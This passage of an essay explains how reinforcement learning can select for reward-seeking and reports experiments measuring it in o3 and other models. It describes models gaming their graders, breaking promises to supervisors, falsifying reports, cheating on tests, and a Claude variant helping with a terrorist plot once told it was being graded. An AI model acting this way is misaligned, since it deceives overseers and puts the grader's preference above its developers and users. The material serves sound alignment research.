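Under this training formula, rare behaviour spreads more slowly than it would in biology. In the example of the two diets, the ratio of animals with the better taste to those without it grew at the same proportional rate however rare the taste was. Under the training formula, the ratio of answers with a behaviour to those without it grows about 25 times more slowly, in proportional terms, when the behaviour appears in 1 per cent of answers than when it appears in half. Going from 1 to 2 per cent takes nearly half of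 the time needed to go from 1 to 50 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the time in the diet example. How often a model shows a behaviour before reinforcement learning therefore strongly affects how quickly that behaviour spreads during training.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes the same two ingredients without the equations. A pattern of thought becomes likely in a trained model if it was fairly likely to begin with and leads to behaviour that gets it selected. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood, applies this to motives, with "fitness" meaning success in training, not reproduction. It treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do very well in training. It also suggests that developers may be able to change training so that good motives do nearly as well.

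Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

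Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in a single environment. A trick that works only there and reward-seeking, the general habit of working out what the grader rewards, both have 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the attempts are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local trick has 100 chances, while reward-seeking still has 10,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the environments are varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs. Singh and colleagues expected a similar division between rewards and learned values in animals.

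We can't use any of these equations to decide whether training is more like evolution or more like learning. The Price equation holds for any population whose makeup changes. In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple model of an individual learning from reward follows, in the limit of small steps, the same equation that biologists use for selection. So we also can't use the equations to explain why animals have proxy rewards.

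### Testing whether a model seeks reward

The reward–desire gap is easier to study in AI than in people, because researchers can change what a model has learned about its rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one case, a user asked a version of o3 from late in training for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

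A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world in which graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, so the model couldn't simply imitate other AIs.

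The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The opposing party is essential because a model that learned only about the grader might assume users want the same thing and adopt the style for the users' sake.

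To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Still, the method is clearly not exact.

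They then tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in favoring the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

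The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
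| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version was less honest than the early one in the first column and more honest in the second. It already broke the promise about as often as the first column shows before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from doing so. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

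*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, also describes two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on their tests. The average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in that of Kimi K2.5, which also had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

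These results don't fit the simplest form of the evolution comparison, which predicts that a learner trained for high scores will want something other than high scores. Later versions of o3 moved towards the grader's preferences. This is still a failure for developers, because the model followed the grader against the leadership's stated wishes. The more closely a model's desires match its reward, the more any difference between that reward and what the developers intended matters.

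The experiment isn't evidence about how human drives arose, because people wrote o3's graders and no population of reward functions competed over generations. It also doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo has probably had far less of this training than o3, so the two results may be compatible.

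Reward-seeking can also be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

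Some observers doubt that models like this are pursuing anyone's approval. In a discussion under *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant points out that Claude Opus readily agrees that users dislike its habit of making results look successful but almost never stops, which looks more like an "overpowering urge" than an attempt to please. Another participant replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cites the o3 experiment.

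Ordinary behaviour fits either account, as it does in the dispute over whether people who seek status are maximising fitness or carrying out inherited programs. A fixed urge to finish tasks would explain why the late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, but not why the rate fell to 9 per cent when only the grader's and the leadership's preferences were swapped.
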